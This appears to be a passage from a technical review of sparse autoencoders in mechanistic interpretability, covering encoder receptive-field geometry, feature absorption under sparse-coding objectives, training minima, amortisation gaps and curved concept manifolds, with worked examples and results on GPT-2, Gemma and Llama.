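A monosemantic latent is active for one concept and nothing else, so its receptive field must contain the activations that belong to that concept and exclude the rest. For every concept to have such a latent, every concept must fit into the kind of region that the encoder allows. Hindupur and colleagues read this as an assumption about the network that is built into each encoder. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the assumption is that every concept is linearly separable, meaning that one flat boundary can separate it from all other data, while with TopK it is that concepts are separable by angle, so that each lies within its own pyramids as seen from the origin.

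Hindupur and colleagues argue that TopK also relies on the assumption that all concepts have the same intrinsic dimension. If the activations for a concept vary in 20 independent directions, an SAE generally needs about 20 active latents to reconstruct them, whereas a concept that varies in two directions needs only about two. TopK uses the same number of latents, k, for both. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents for one concept than for another, so they don't need this assumption.

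The argument for equal dimension concerns how well the SAE can reconstruct a concept, whereas the argument about shapes concerns whether a latent can isolate it. The argument for equal dimension also doesn't follow from the projection set alone, because that set includes codes with fewer than k active latents. TopK returns such a code only if fewer than k entries of v are positive. Zhu and colleagues note that this seldom happens, because k is usually much smaller than the number of latents. In practice, then, exactly k latents are usually active.

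Hindupur and colleagues call the link between the shape of receptive fields and the arrangement of concepts a duality because it works in both directions. One can work out which arrangements of concepts suit a given encoder, or design an encoder to suit the way a network is known to arrange its concepts. They used the second approach to design their own SAE, SpaDE.

They sometimes describe the requirement as a match between the receptive field and the structure of the concept, but a monosemantic latent needs less than that. For example, a half-space can separate a round cluster at the edge of the data from everything else, even though their shapes differ, because any empty space it also contains doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues prove the exact condition for a ReLU latent. It compares the smallest convex region (one with no holes or dents) around the activations that have the concept with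 the smallest convex region around those that lack it. A single latent can isolate the concept if and only if the two regions have no point in common, counting the boundary of the second region as part of it.

If a new kind of input falls into the empty part of the half-space, the latent will be active for it too. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between separating a concept from the existing data and approximating its actual shape, which is a stricter test.

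### Directions do not guarantee flat boundaries

The linear representation hypothesis doesn't imply linear separability. As the three arrows show, a concept can have its own direction without being linearly separable. If the hypothesis did imply separability, the argument would matter less, because ReLU would suit any network that stores its concepts as directions.

Suppose that concept 1 sometimes appears alone with strength 1, and sometimes appears faintly, with strength 0.2, next to concept 2 or concept 3 at strength 1. The activations are then

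(1, 0),  (−0.3, 0.87),  (−0.3, −0.87).

These points are the corners of a triangle that contains the origin, which is the activation when no concept is present. A ReLU latent is active on a half-plane, and a half-plane that contains all three corners contains the whole triangle. So any ReLU latent that is active whenever concept 1 is present is also active when no concept is present, whatever its weights and bias.

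Sparse coding could handle this case. With the three arrows as its dictionary and a very small penalty, its codes for the three activations would be close to (1, 0, 0), (0.2, 1, 0) and (0.2, 0, 1), and its code for the origin would be (0, 0, 0). The first entry is nonzero exactly when concept 1 is present. Here the dictionary is right and the sparse code is unique, but a one-step ReLU encoder can't compute it. Making the dictionary larger wouldn't help, because each additional latent would have another half-plane as its receptive field. This is the clearest conflict with the view that one large dictionary is enough. Peng and colleagues show when the right sparse code is unique, but that doesn't ensure that a particular encoder can compute it.

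Still, the arrows in the example overlap heavily, which exaggerates the problem for a large network. In thousands of dimensions, the directions can be nearly perpendicular, and a flat boundary then fails mainly for concepts that are only faintly present.

Flat boundaries are also less restrictive in high dimensions than two-dimensional drawings suggest. In n dimensions, a flat boundary can divide n + 1 points in any way, unless the points all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension. Ten tight clusters in 768 dimensions are therefore almost certain to be linearly separable, whereas six in a plane may well not be. We can't tell from the duality alone how often a real network breaks the assumption.

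Hindupur and colleagues also limited their study to mutually exclusive concepts, whereas most descriptions of superposition assume that an activation usually contains several concepts at once. They say that their argument still holds in that case, and the condition for a half-space carries over as long as we compare the inputs that have a concept with those that lack it. But overlap between the receptive fields of two latents is no longer a fault, because an input that contains two concepts should activate both latents, which TopK with k = 1 cannot do.

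### What the bilevel formulation adds

The bilevel formulation alone does not impose these limits, because any encoder f solves some inner problem. If we let F be the squared distance between π and f(x), the best π is f(x). This is true whether f is a single layer, a deep network or even a table of random numbers.

A less trivial version of the same point comes from Combettes and Pesquet. They consider functions of one number that never decrease, never change faster than their input, and are zero at zero. Every such function, they prove, solves a problem of the form

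minimise φ(π) + ½(v − π)²

for some convex function φ that is smallest at zero. ReLU belongs to this class, and so do many functions that produce no sparsity at all, such as the hyperbolic tangent. JumpReLU does not, because it has a jump, but Zhu and colleagues' charge per active latent covers it with a φ that is not convex. The existence of an inner problem therefore tells us almost nothing about an encoder.

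The inner problem is also not unique. Hindupur and colleagues present ReLU as a projection onto the non-negative codes, with no sparsity penalty, which gives max(v, 0). Zhu and colleagues add an L1 penalty, which gives max(v − λ, 0). Since v already includes a learned bias, subtracting λ only changes the value of that bias, so the two problems describe the same family of encoders.

The two groups start from nearly the same position but criticize different things. Zhu and colleagues object to the ban on negative codes because, they argue, some concepts have two opposite sides, such as male and female, and an SAE with non-negative codes must either use a separate latent for each side or lose one of them. Hindupur and colleagues keep the ban and defend it because they want to explain each activation as a sum of positive contributions. Whether an SAE with one latent for "male" and another for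 "female" has missed a concept depends on whether gender counts as one concept or two.

Hindupur and colleagues' argument therefore rests on the receptive fields, which don't depend on how one writes the inner problem. The claim about half-spaces is exact for ReLU and JumpReLU, and the claim about angles holds for TopK encoders without separate biases.

A latent can activate for a concept even when the encoder's geometry prevents it from isolating that concept. In the example of three clusters on a line, a ReLU latent can be active for the middle cluster every time it appears, but it must also be active for at least one of the others, so the SAE mixes the concept up with its neighbours rather than missing it. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the limits when they write in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a blog post about the paper, that if a concept lies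 outside the encoder's geometric bounds, "the latent unit will never activate for it".

### One latent or a group of latents

All of this assumes that finding a concept means having a single latent for it, which is the strictest meaning. If a group of latents can represent a concept together, the same encoders can find many more concepts. For example, two ReLU latents can pick out the middle cluster without error, even though neither is monosemantic. One is active beyond a distance of 1.5 and the other below 2.5, so both are active only for the middle cluster.

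Zhang and colleagues studied groups of this type, in which a concept counts as present when every latent in the group is active. Such a group can isolate a concept if the smallest convex region around the concept's data contains no other data, even at its edges. This condition is weaker than the one for a single latent, because different latents can exclude different parts of the other data.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight clusters in a plane, one of which was surrounded by others. For that cluster, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, and a group of seven reached 0.887. With TopK, a single latent reached 0.441 and a group of three reached 0.958. These figures are from the best of ten training runs, so one should expect lower scores from a typical run.

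A dictionary can also represent more concepts with groups of latents than with single latents. A thousand latents can represent at most a thousand concepts individually, but they form 499,500 pairs. That number is an upper limit, because many pairs would never be active together or would not match any concept. With TopK, a group can have at most k members, since they all have to be active at once.

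Even groups have limits under this rule. In the example with the faint concept, the origin lies inside the triangle, so any group of ReLU latents that are all active at the three corners will also be active at the origin. A concept whose activations form a ring around another concept has the same problem. A looser rule could avoid it. For example, one could divide the ring into short arcs, assign a group to each arc, and count the concept as present when any of these groups is fully active. With enough half-spaces, such combinations can mark out almost any region. The encoder would then hardly limit which concepts an SAE can represent, but someone would have to find the right combination for each concept, and the dictionary would no longer be a list of concepts that one can look up.

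The shape of the receptive field also seems to matter on real data. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of photographs from ten classes and of sentences from reviews rated one to five stars. Among the ReLU SAEs, 13 of these 15 labelled concepts got their best score from a group of latents. Across both designs, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single TopK latent. This supports one claim by Hindupur and colleagues, that TopK's more flexible regions can isolate concepts that a single half-space can't. The concepts could still be linearly separable, though, because ReLU training may fail to find a good boundary that exists. In Zhang and colleagues' two-dimensional data, a single half-space could isolate one of the concepts perfectly, but the best single latent of some ReLU SAEs had an F1 of only 0.475 for it, while three latents together had 0.996.

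A low score may also reflect the label people chose. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and looked for latents that correspond to the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most selective latent active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. For example, the latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it stood for a "b" near the start of the token. The encoder may have failed to isolate the first letter, or the network itself may use something closer to "b near the start". The F1 score can't distinguish between these explanations, and the duality argument applies only to concepts the network has.

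### The comparison with disentanglement

Hindupur and colleagues compare their argument with a result about disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate factors behind a set of data without using labels. For images, these factors might be an object's shape, colour and position. Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that an autoencoder is not guaranteed to recover the true factors unless its design includes assumptions about how they produce the data.

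Suppose two factors, a and b, are independent and have the same normal distribution with mean zero. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and have that same distribution. Both pairs explain the data equally well, so no amount of data is enough to identify the true pair.

Assuming sparsity can distinguish the true factors, a and b, from their sum and difference. If a and b are usually zero and seldom appear together, then most inputs that contain either one need only one active latent for the true factors, but two for the sum and difference, which are both nonzero on those inputs. Because SAEs build in this assumption, Locatello and colleagues' result doesn't rule out their success, but it does imply that they can be expected to succeed only if something like sparsity is true of the network.

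The two arguments also describe different failures. With the normal distributions, several answers fit equally well and nothing favours the true one. In the example with the faint concept, the sparsest answer is unique and correct, but the ReLU encoder can't compute it. Hindupur and colleagues consider their result more concrete than the earlier one because it states which assumptions the popular SAEs make.

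Fixing one of these failures can make the other worse. An encoder with several layers could have receptive fields of almost any shape, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that encoders which carry out several steps of the sparse coding algorithm would produce more accurate codes but require more computation. But an encoder that can mark out any region can also mark out regions that correspond to no concept, so a more flexible encoder depends more on a training objective that favours the right regions. Hindupur and colleagues say there may be no single best SAE design unless it takes into account enough of the relevant properties of the data, so they do not claim to have ruled out a universal SAE.

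Disentanglement researchers responded to their own impossibility result by giving models extra information, such as two views of the same image or consecutive video frames. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that SAEs could similarly use the correlations between tokens in a sentence, or the similarity between activations in adjacent layers.

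## The view that the training objective distorts the dictionary whatever the encoder

Even an encoder that returned the best possible code for every activation might leave concepts out, because the objective determines which code and dictionary count as best. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies the sparse coding problem without an encoder, using non-negative codes, atoms of length 1 and an L1 penalty. Dorrell doesn't assume that the network stores its concepts as directions, or that they are sparse, and asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises the objective. Some pairs of concepts can never have separate latents in such a dictionary, so better training would not help to find them.

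### A condition on pairs of latents

No small change to the codes can lower the objective at an optimum. Dorrell uses this fact to show that, for any two latents A and B, B's activity must still range widely enough while A is off. Specifically, if B's activity on each input where A is off is divided by B's average activity over the whole dataset, then 1 − cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest of the resulting values, where θ is the angle between the two latents' atoms.

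Suppose B is active on 10% of inputs, always with strength 1, and is independent of A. Its average activity is 0.1, so while A is off, B's activity divided by that average is 0 on most inputs and 10 on the rest. Since 1 − cos θ is always between 0 and 2, the pair passes at any angle.

A pair can fail if A and B are never off together, because the smallest value is then above 0 and may exceed 1 − cos θ when the atoms point in similar directions. A pair also fails if B is never active without A, because all of B's values are then 0 and the condition would hold only if the two atoms were identical (cos θ = 1).

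The full condition requires the vector of 1 − cos θ values for all the other latents to equal a weighted average of the vectors of their rescaled activities on the inputs where A is off.

### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both survive

Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" latent would never be active unless the "dog" latent was also active. By Dorrell's condition, an optimal dictionary cannot contain both.

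Suppose the network stores the two concepts as perpendicular unit vectors, so that an ordinary dog has the activation w_dog and a labrador has w_dog + w_lab. With one atom for each direction, the code for a labrador is (1, 1), and its activities sum to 2. If the second atom instead points along w_dog + w_lab, which has length √2, the second latent alone can reconstruct the labrador activation with an activity of 1.41, and the dog latent can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good, but the L1 penalty is lower by 0.59λ for every labrador.

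Training can reach this solution gradually. If the labrador atom turns by a small angle φ (in radians) towards the dog direction, the sum of the activities falls from 2 to about 2 − φ. If labradors often appeared without the dog direction, turning the atom would worsen the reconstruction, because it would add some "dog" to inputs that have none, and a non-negative code can't subtract it.

The result is a dog latent that does not activate on labradors, a pattern called feature absorption. Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024), where a latent for words that start with S was inactive on the word "short". They had already shown that absorption lowers the loss when the narrow concept occurs only together with the broad one. Dorrell extends this result to concepts stored at any angle and connects it to feature splitting.

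In one well-known case of splitting, a small SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger SAE had separate latents for base64 digits, base64 letters and encoded ASCII text. Splitting replaces a parent category and its children with categories that exclude one another. Dorrell argues that absorption does the same, except that one of the new categories is the parent without one of its children, such as "dogs other than labradors".

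Mutually exclusive categories meet the condition easily. They always meet it if their atoms are perpendicular and some inputs belong to none of the categories. They also meet it, whatever the angles between their atoms, if for each category the others together cover no more than half of the inputs.

Absorption lowers the dog latent's recall. If a fifth of dogs are labradors, the latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. Someone who relied on this latent alone would miss every labrador and might conclude that the network doesn't represent labradors as dogs. If splitting leaves only latents for single breeds, the SAE has found "dog" only on the looser reading, as with the five narrow dog latents described earlier.

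The pair condition rules out only strict hierarchies, and real ones have exceptions. If even one input contains "labrador" without "dog", the pair may meet the condition, but the objective still favours absorption in many such cases. In the example above, with λ = 0.1 and no constant vector in the decoder, the absorbed dictionary has the lower objective as long as fewer than about 11% of labrador inputs lack the dog direction.

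### Tests on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the condition on a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents. Other researchers had trained it on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, using OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. On about 65,000 tokens from the same collection, roughly 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents broke the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs and still no violation.

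This is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests. A latent that is active on 0.5% of tokens averages only 0.005 times its usual active value across all tokens. Since 1 − cos θ is at most 2, a child latent exceeds the upper limit if it rises above 1% of that usual value on a single token where the parent is off. A noisy child latent could easily do so by accident. The test shows that the SAE's common latents include no strict parent-child pairs, but it can't show that the SAE is close to an optimum.

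To check that the test could fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE to the same text at other layers, where its dictionary should fit less well.

| Layer | Normalised error | Pairs that break the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Dorrell concludes that violations increase with distance from the training layer, and they clearly do at layers 4 and 6. But at layers 7 and 9 the normalised error roughly doubled with no violations, and at layer 10 only three pairs failed, even though the reconstruction was worse than predicting the mean. The reconstruction error was therefore more sensitive than the pair test in detecting that a dictionary no longer fits.

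The violations show how a latent's meaning can change. Of the 22 violations at layer 6, 18 involved the same parent latent. At layer 8 this latent was active on 6–38% of tokens near the start of a passage, but at layer 6 it was active on all of them, so every latent that responds only to early tokens became its child.

German and French Wikipedia and computer code also produced violations, but three further collections of mostly English text did not. One latent responded to foreign words inside English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French text it was active so often that latents for ordinary grammar were never active without it. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of one that had responded to islands and beaches in English. An SAE's latents can therefore form hierarchies on new data that they didn't form on the training data.

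Dorrell also tested larger sets of latents, but only for the 25 latents closest to failing. None of the 25 failed on English, German or French text, but two failed on code in general and three on Python.

### Which concepts an optimal dictionary can leave out

The residual is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction, and it contains any concept that no latent represents. Dorrell derives a similar condition for the relation between a latent and the residual. An optimal dictionary can omit a concept if the concept still varies widely while each latent is off, and a heavier sparsity penalty makes omission easier.

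Hierarchies are a problem here too, because a missing concept can distort the direction of one that the SAE did find. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador". The optimal dog atom then points partly toward "labrador", even if the network stores the two concepts along perpendicular directions, w_dog and w_lab. If a fifth of dogs are labradors, most inputs contain no dog, and the penalty is very small, the atom that gives the lowest squared error points roughly along w_dog + 0.24w_lab. Anyone who used this atom to add "dog" to the model's activations would also add a little "labrador".

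In a softer hierarchy, one concept is strongest when another is present but also appears weakly without it, as "yellow" does with "daytime" in Dorrell's example. An optimal dictionary with a "daytime" latent can leave "yellow" in the residual, unless the directions of the two concepts point away from each other.

For the GPT-2 small SAE, the residual condition held on OpenWebText and on all the English, German and French text Dorrell tried. It failed on code, slightly for the full SAE and more clearly for a version with 768 latents.

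The residual also shows whether a larger dictionary would help. Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ times the sum of the activities. If a solution meets the earlier conditions and no residual is longer than λ, adding latents can't lower the objective. A concept that changes activations by less than λ may therefore never get a latent, however large the dictionary. In the GPT-2 small SAE, λ was typically about 2.3, while the residuals had a standard deviation of about 3 along the direction in which they varied most, so more latents should have lowered the objective.

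### What happens as the dictionary grows without limit

If the reconstruction of an activation x is exact, the activities must sum to at least the distance from the decoder's constant vector c to x, because every atom has length 1. A single atom pointing from c to x reaches this minimum, while two atoms in different directions always need a larger sum. With enough latents, the best dictionary therefore has one atom for each ray that starts at c and passes through some of the data.

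The three arrows in the plane illustrate this. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. Reconstructing it from the atoms w₁ and w₂ takes a total activity of 2, but an atom pointing in its direction would need only 1. With room for more atoms, the dictionary would gain this one, and its latent would mean "concepts 1 and 2 together, in equal strength". An activation with concept 1 at twice the strength of concept 2 points in a different direction and would get another latent.

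This undermines the hope that a dictionary will be complete if it is large enough. A dictionary can be too large as well as too small, and nobody knows how many concepts a real network has. If the invented vocabulary that Peng and colleagues describe had no size limit, it would contain "sidewalktree" and a separate word for every other scene. This doesn't contradict their uniqueness theorem, which compares dictionaries of the same size.

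Splitting can stop if the data lie on only a few rays. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. In the conference abstract of *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell says that larger SAEs can stop splitting for this reason, while the full paper says that splitting continues endlessly. The two statements are compatible, but the second seems closer to the truth for language models, because two different tokens would almost never have activations on exactly the same ray.

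For a concept that varies along a single line, c lies at the median of the data when the penalty is small. If the concept is absent from more than half of the inputs, the median is the "absent" value, the remaining data all lie on one side of it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise the data extend in both directions from c, and the concept gets two latents with opposite atoms. Earlier work on Gemma 2 had found such opposite pairs among latents that were active on 10–50% of tokens. Each pair could easily be mistaken for two concepts in the network when the objective has split one.

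Practical SAEs are far from the limit. Even the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which was still gaining new concepts, had far fewer live latents than the number of distinct activations such a model produces. The limit therefore shows the direction of the pressure but not its strength at a given dictionary size. The proof also assumes an L1 penalty. Reducing the sum of latent activations doesn't in itself lower a TopK SAE's loss, but silencing the dog latent on labradors frees one of the k places for another concept, so a TopK SAE presumably faces a similar pressure.

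### Solutions that are not unique or not the best

Dorrell describes what happens if training succeeds, but training may also stop at a worse solution. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) study this under the favourable assumptions that concepts are directions, are independent, and are so sparse that nearly every input contains at most one.

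They show that the SAE's loss is then piecewise biconvex. Going downhill on a convex function always leads to its lowest value. The SAE's loss is convex in the decoder if the encoder stays fixed, and convex in the encoder if the decoder stays fixed and each latent keeps responding to the same concepts. It isn't convex in both together, so training can reach a partial minimum, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement, although a much better solution exists.

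Their smallest example has two concepts, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, at most one of which can be active at a time. Suppose latent 2 is dead, and latent 1 has the atom (½, ½) and an activity of 1 for both concepts. Both reconstructions are then (½, ½), and the squared errors add up to 1. This atom is the best one for this encoder because it is the average of the two activations, and an activity of 1 is the best choice for this atom. Giving each concept its own latent would reduce the error to 0, but latent 2 would have to become active.

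Tang and colleagues prove that every grouping of the concepts in which at least one latent responds to several concepts has such a partial minimum, provided that the encoder can produce the grouping. A partial minimum doesn't necessarily trap training, because training adjusts the encoder and decoder together. But in a 131,072-latent SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, restarting the dead latents after 5,000 steps lowered the final loss, which is consistent with some training runs getting stuck.

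Tang and colleagues also explain absorption as one of the groupings at which training can stop early. Dorrell sees it as part of the best solution. Better training would therefore remove absorption if Tang and colleagues are right, but make it complete if Dorrell is right. The labrador calculation supports Dorrell whenever the loss includes a sparsity penalty, but the loss that Tang and colleagues analyse has none.

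The missing sparsity penalty also limits their other main result, that an SAE can reach zero loss without recovering a single concept. The dictionary of opposites is one such solution, but a sparsity penalty would rule it out. The result therefore doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, which requires a sparse code.

Tang and colleagues then trained several SAEs on synthetic data with 1,000 known concepts in 768 dimensions, using 16,000 latents. TopK recovered 85% of the concepts, while ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none. This difference may not be due to the encoder, because the ReLU SAE had 2,787 active latents per input and the JumpReLU SAE had 1,572, although only about 10 concepts were present. A stronger sparsity penalty might have changed the outcome. The TopK result is more informative because 15% of the concepts were missing even with 16 latents per concept and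 data that met the linear representation hypothesis exactly.

Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions that the researcher already knows. It raised the TopK figure to 88%. For a real network, someone would first have to label examples of the known concepts, which gives up part of the appeal of SAEs.

### When recovery does hold

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE recovers every concept under two conditions. Concepts must be extremely sparse, so that nearly every input contains only one, and no two concept directions may have a positive cosine. Under these conditions, the true dictionary is the only optimal one if there are exactly as many latents as concepts. Their SAE uses the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, and has no bias and no sparsity penalty.

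The second condition is very restrictive. Dorrell notes that in n dimensions, at most 2n directions can have no positive cosines with one another, so 4,096 dimensions allow at most 8,192 concepts. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, related latents such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz had similar directions, which the condition forbids. But recovery may still be possible in cases the theorem doesn't cover. Cui and colleagues ran a simulation with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, five times as many as the condition allows, and each latent still responded to fewer concepts as the concepts became sparser.

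When several concepts are present at once, the SAE can fail even with the right dictionary. In one example, three concepts are represented by arrows at 120° to each other, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), so it misses two of the three concepts.

The one-step encoder loses the second concept, but the network's own arrangement of the arrows hides the third. The arrows add up to zero, so the strengths (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce exactly the same activation as (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and no method can tell from the activation that the third concept was present. A full search with a small L1 penalty would return a code close to (0.4, 0.2, 0), which includes the second concept.

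### Separating the encoder from the objective

The amortisation gap is the loss in code quality from using a one-step encoder instead of a full search. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the standard encoder can't recover every sparse code when there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more concepts can be present at once, even when a full search could. With 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, the encoder computes 16 numbers from only 8 independent ones, and applying the same simple function to each of the 16 can't recover all the sparse codes. The theorem covers all possible sparse codes at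 once, so the gap between the encoder and a full search may still be small on the inputs that actually occur.

O'Neill and colleagues tested the codes and the dictionary separately on synthetic data to find out which one a failure comes from. They trained the encoder first with the true codes as targets, then with the true dictionary, and finally with neither. They report that better methods of computing the codes brought substantial gains for little extra computation. On GPT-2, encoders with more layers also produced more interpretable latents than a standard SAE did.

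By contrast, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) later found that replacing the encoder of trained SAEs with FISTA, an iterative search for the best sparse code, hardly improved the recovery of the true concepts when the dictionary was left unchanged. The dictionary's atoms pointed in the wrong directions, and no choice of code can correct that. The two results are compatible because a better search helps only if the dictionary is good enough to begin with.

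Replacing the encoder only after training can understate the encoder's effect, because it also influenced which dictionary the SAE learned. A fairer comparison also uses the full search during training. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, this method also failed with 5,000 latents. Its atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true directions, and it recovered the concepts about as well as the SAEs did. The one-step encoder therefore can't be the only problem, but the failure could come from either the objective or the training process.

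If we know the true dictionary, we can tell these two apart by comparing objective values. In the labrador example, the true dictionary has a higher (worse) objective value than the absorbed one, so the problem comes from the objective. In the example from Tang and colleagues with one dead latent, the true dictionary has an error of 0 and the learned one has an error of 1, so the training process is the cause. In the earlier example of the faint concept, a full search with the true dictionary finds the right code but a ReLU encoder can't, so the encoder is the cause. We can't make these comparisons for a real network because we don't know its true dictionary.

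The encoder can distort the dictionary even when the amortisation gap is small. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) expect the gap to be small on data like the training data, but find that constraints on the encoder still change the dictionary. Suppose the encoder must use the atoms as its weights, with no bias. If two active latents should have activities z₁ and z₂, and their atoms have a cosine similarity of ρ, the encoder computes z₁ + ρz₂ for the first latent. This is correct only if ρ is zero, so training makes atoms nearly perpendicular when their latents are often active together, whether or not the network represents those concepts that way. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the constrained designs had less overlap between such atoms than designs with a bias or separate encoder weights.

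## The view that concepts are curved shapes rather than directions

In most of the examples so far, each concept had one direction, but the weekdays formed a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that networks also represent many other concepts as curves or surfaces. An SAE preserves the shape but scatters it over many latents, so looking at the latents one at a time doesn't reveal it.

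### An activation as a sum of points on shapes

Bhalla and colleagues replace each direction in the linear representation hypothesis with a manifold, a smooth curve or surface that may bend. If S is the set of concepts present in an input, the activation is

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the concepts i in S,

where mᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept i, and fᵢ places that point in activation space. For a sentence about a hot Tuesday, one term might be a point on a circle of weekdays and another a point on a curve of temperatures. As before, each input contains only a few of the network's concepts. If a manifold is a ray, which is a half-line from the origin, its term is just a direction multiplied by a strength. The direction model is therefore the special case in which every manifold is a ray.

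The circle of weekdays lies in a plane, so two directions can also describe it. But two independent directions would allow any point in the plane, including the centre of the circle, where no weekday lies. The manifold model adds a claim about which combinations occur.

A shape can take up more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. A circle needs one coordinate, the angle, but takes up two dimensions. A helix also needs one coordinate but takes up three. Bhalla and colleagues call the number of dimensions a shape takes up its embedding dimension, and this determines how many atoms an SAE needs to reconstruct the shape.

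They use the model because it lets them define precisely what capturing a shape would mean. They don't claim that real networks fit it exactly, and they admit that the word "manifold" partly expresses a hope.

### Evidence that networks use the shapes

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, give the most detailed evidence that a network uses the curves found in plots of its activations, rather than producing them as a by-product. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to keep count of the characters since the last line break. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance.

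Removing this part of the activation at an early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. Replacing it with the average for a different count could change whether the model broke the line.

The curve also explains how the model detects that a line is nearly full. Some of its attention heads, the components that compare tokens at different positions, compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which has a similar curve. Such a head rotates the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This raises the highest cosine similarity between the two curves from about 0.25 to almost 1, and the head responds strongly just before the end of the line. If the count were stored along a single direction, the head could only multiply it by the width, and the product would grow steadily without peaking at the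 end of the line.

Even so, a linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that a network stores a concept along one direction.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which path an activation takes between two values of a concept. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations at layer 28 for each answer, and fitted a curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another, for example from Tuesday to Friday, either along the curve or in a straight line.

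Moving along the curve changed the model's answer from one day to the next in order. Moving in a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any day. This is because a straight line can pass close to the centre, where all seven days are about equally far away. On a perfect circle, for example, Tuesday and Friday are 154° apart, so the midpoint of the line between them is only 22% of the radius from the centre.

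Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far each path strayed from it. They then ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their normal curve and checking how closely the resulting path matched the curve of activations (1 is a perfect match).

| Concept | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line | Match, path from the search | Match, straight line |
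|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight lines strayed 2.8 times as far. This isn't very surprising, because the curve passes through the averages for the days in between and the straight line misses them. The reverse test is better evidence, because the search optimized only for the outputs and still found paths close to the curve. The match was much weaker for ages.

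Goodfire, an interpretability company where many of the researchers behind both papers work, calls the evidence for curved structure in neural networks "abundant and undeniable". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B has a general-purpose addition mechanism that works on circular representations of numbers. But most of these examples involve concepts with an obvious order or cycle, such as dates, ages, colours and positions. They show that some important concepts are curved, but are much weaker evidence about concepts such as sycophancy or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) searched more broadly across visual concepts, using dictionaries made of groups of directions, and typically found concepts with two to four dimensions.

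### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved concept.

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on the shape. The group has no more atoms than the shape has embedding dimensions, and its latents work like a set of coordinates.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own patch of the shape, and few are active at any one point.
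- **Dilution:** several overlapping latents are active at each point, and the set of active latents changes gradually along the shape. The total is often about ten times the embedding dimension, and no compact group can replace it.

A circle of radius 1 around the origin shows how the same concept can take different forms. If the dictionary has n atoms spaced evenly around the circle and only one latent may be active, the best code for a point uses the nearest atom, which is at most π/n radians away. The relative error is the sine of the angle between the point and that atom, so it is at most sin(π/n), or about 0.26 for 12 atoms and 0.10 for 32. The normalised error, which averages the squared errors, is 0.023 for 12 atoms and 0.003 for 32. The SAE can therefore reconstruct the circle with low average error while splitting it into arcs, each represented by a different latent.

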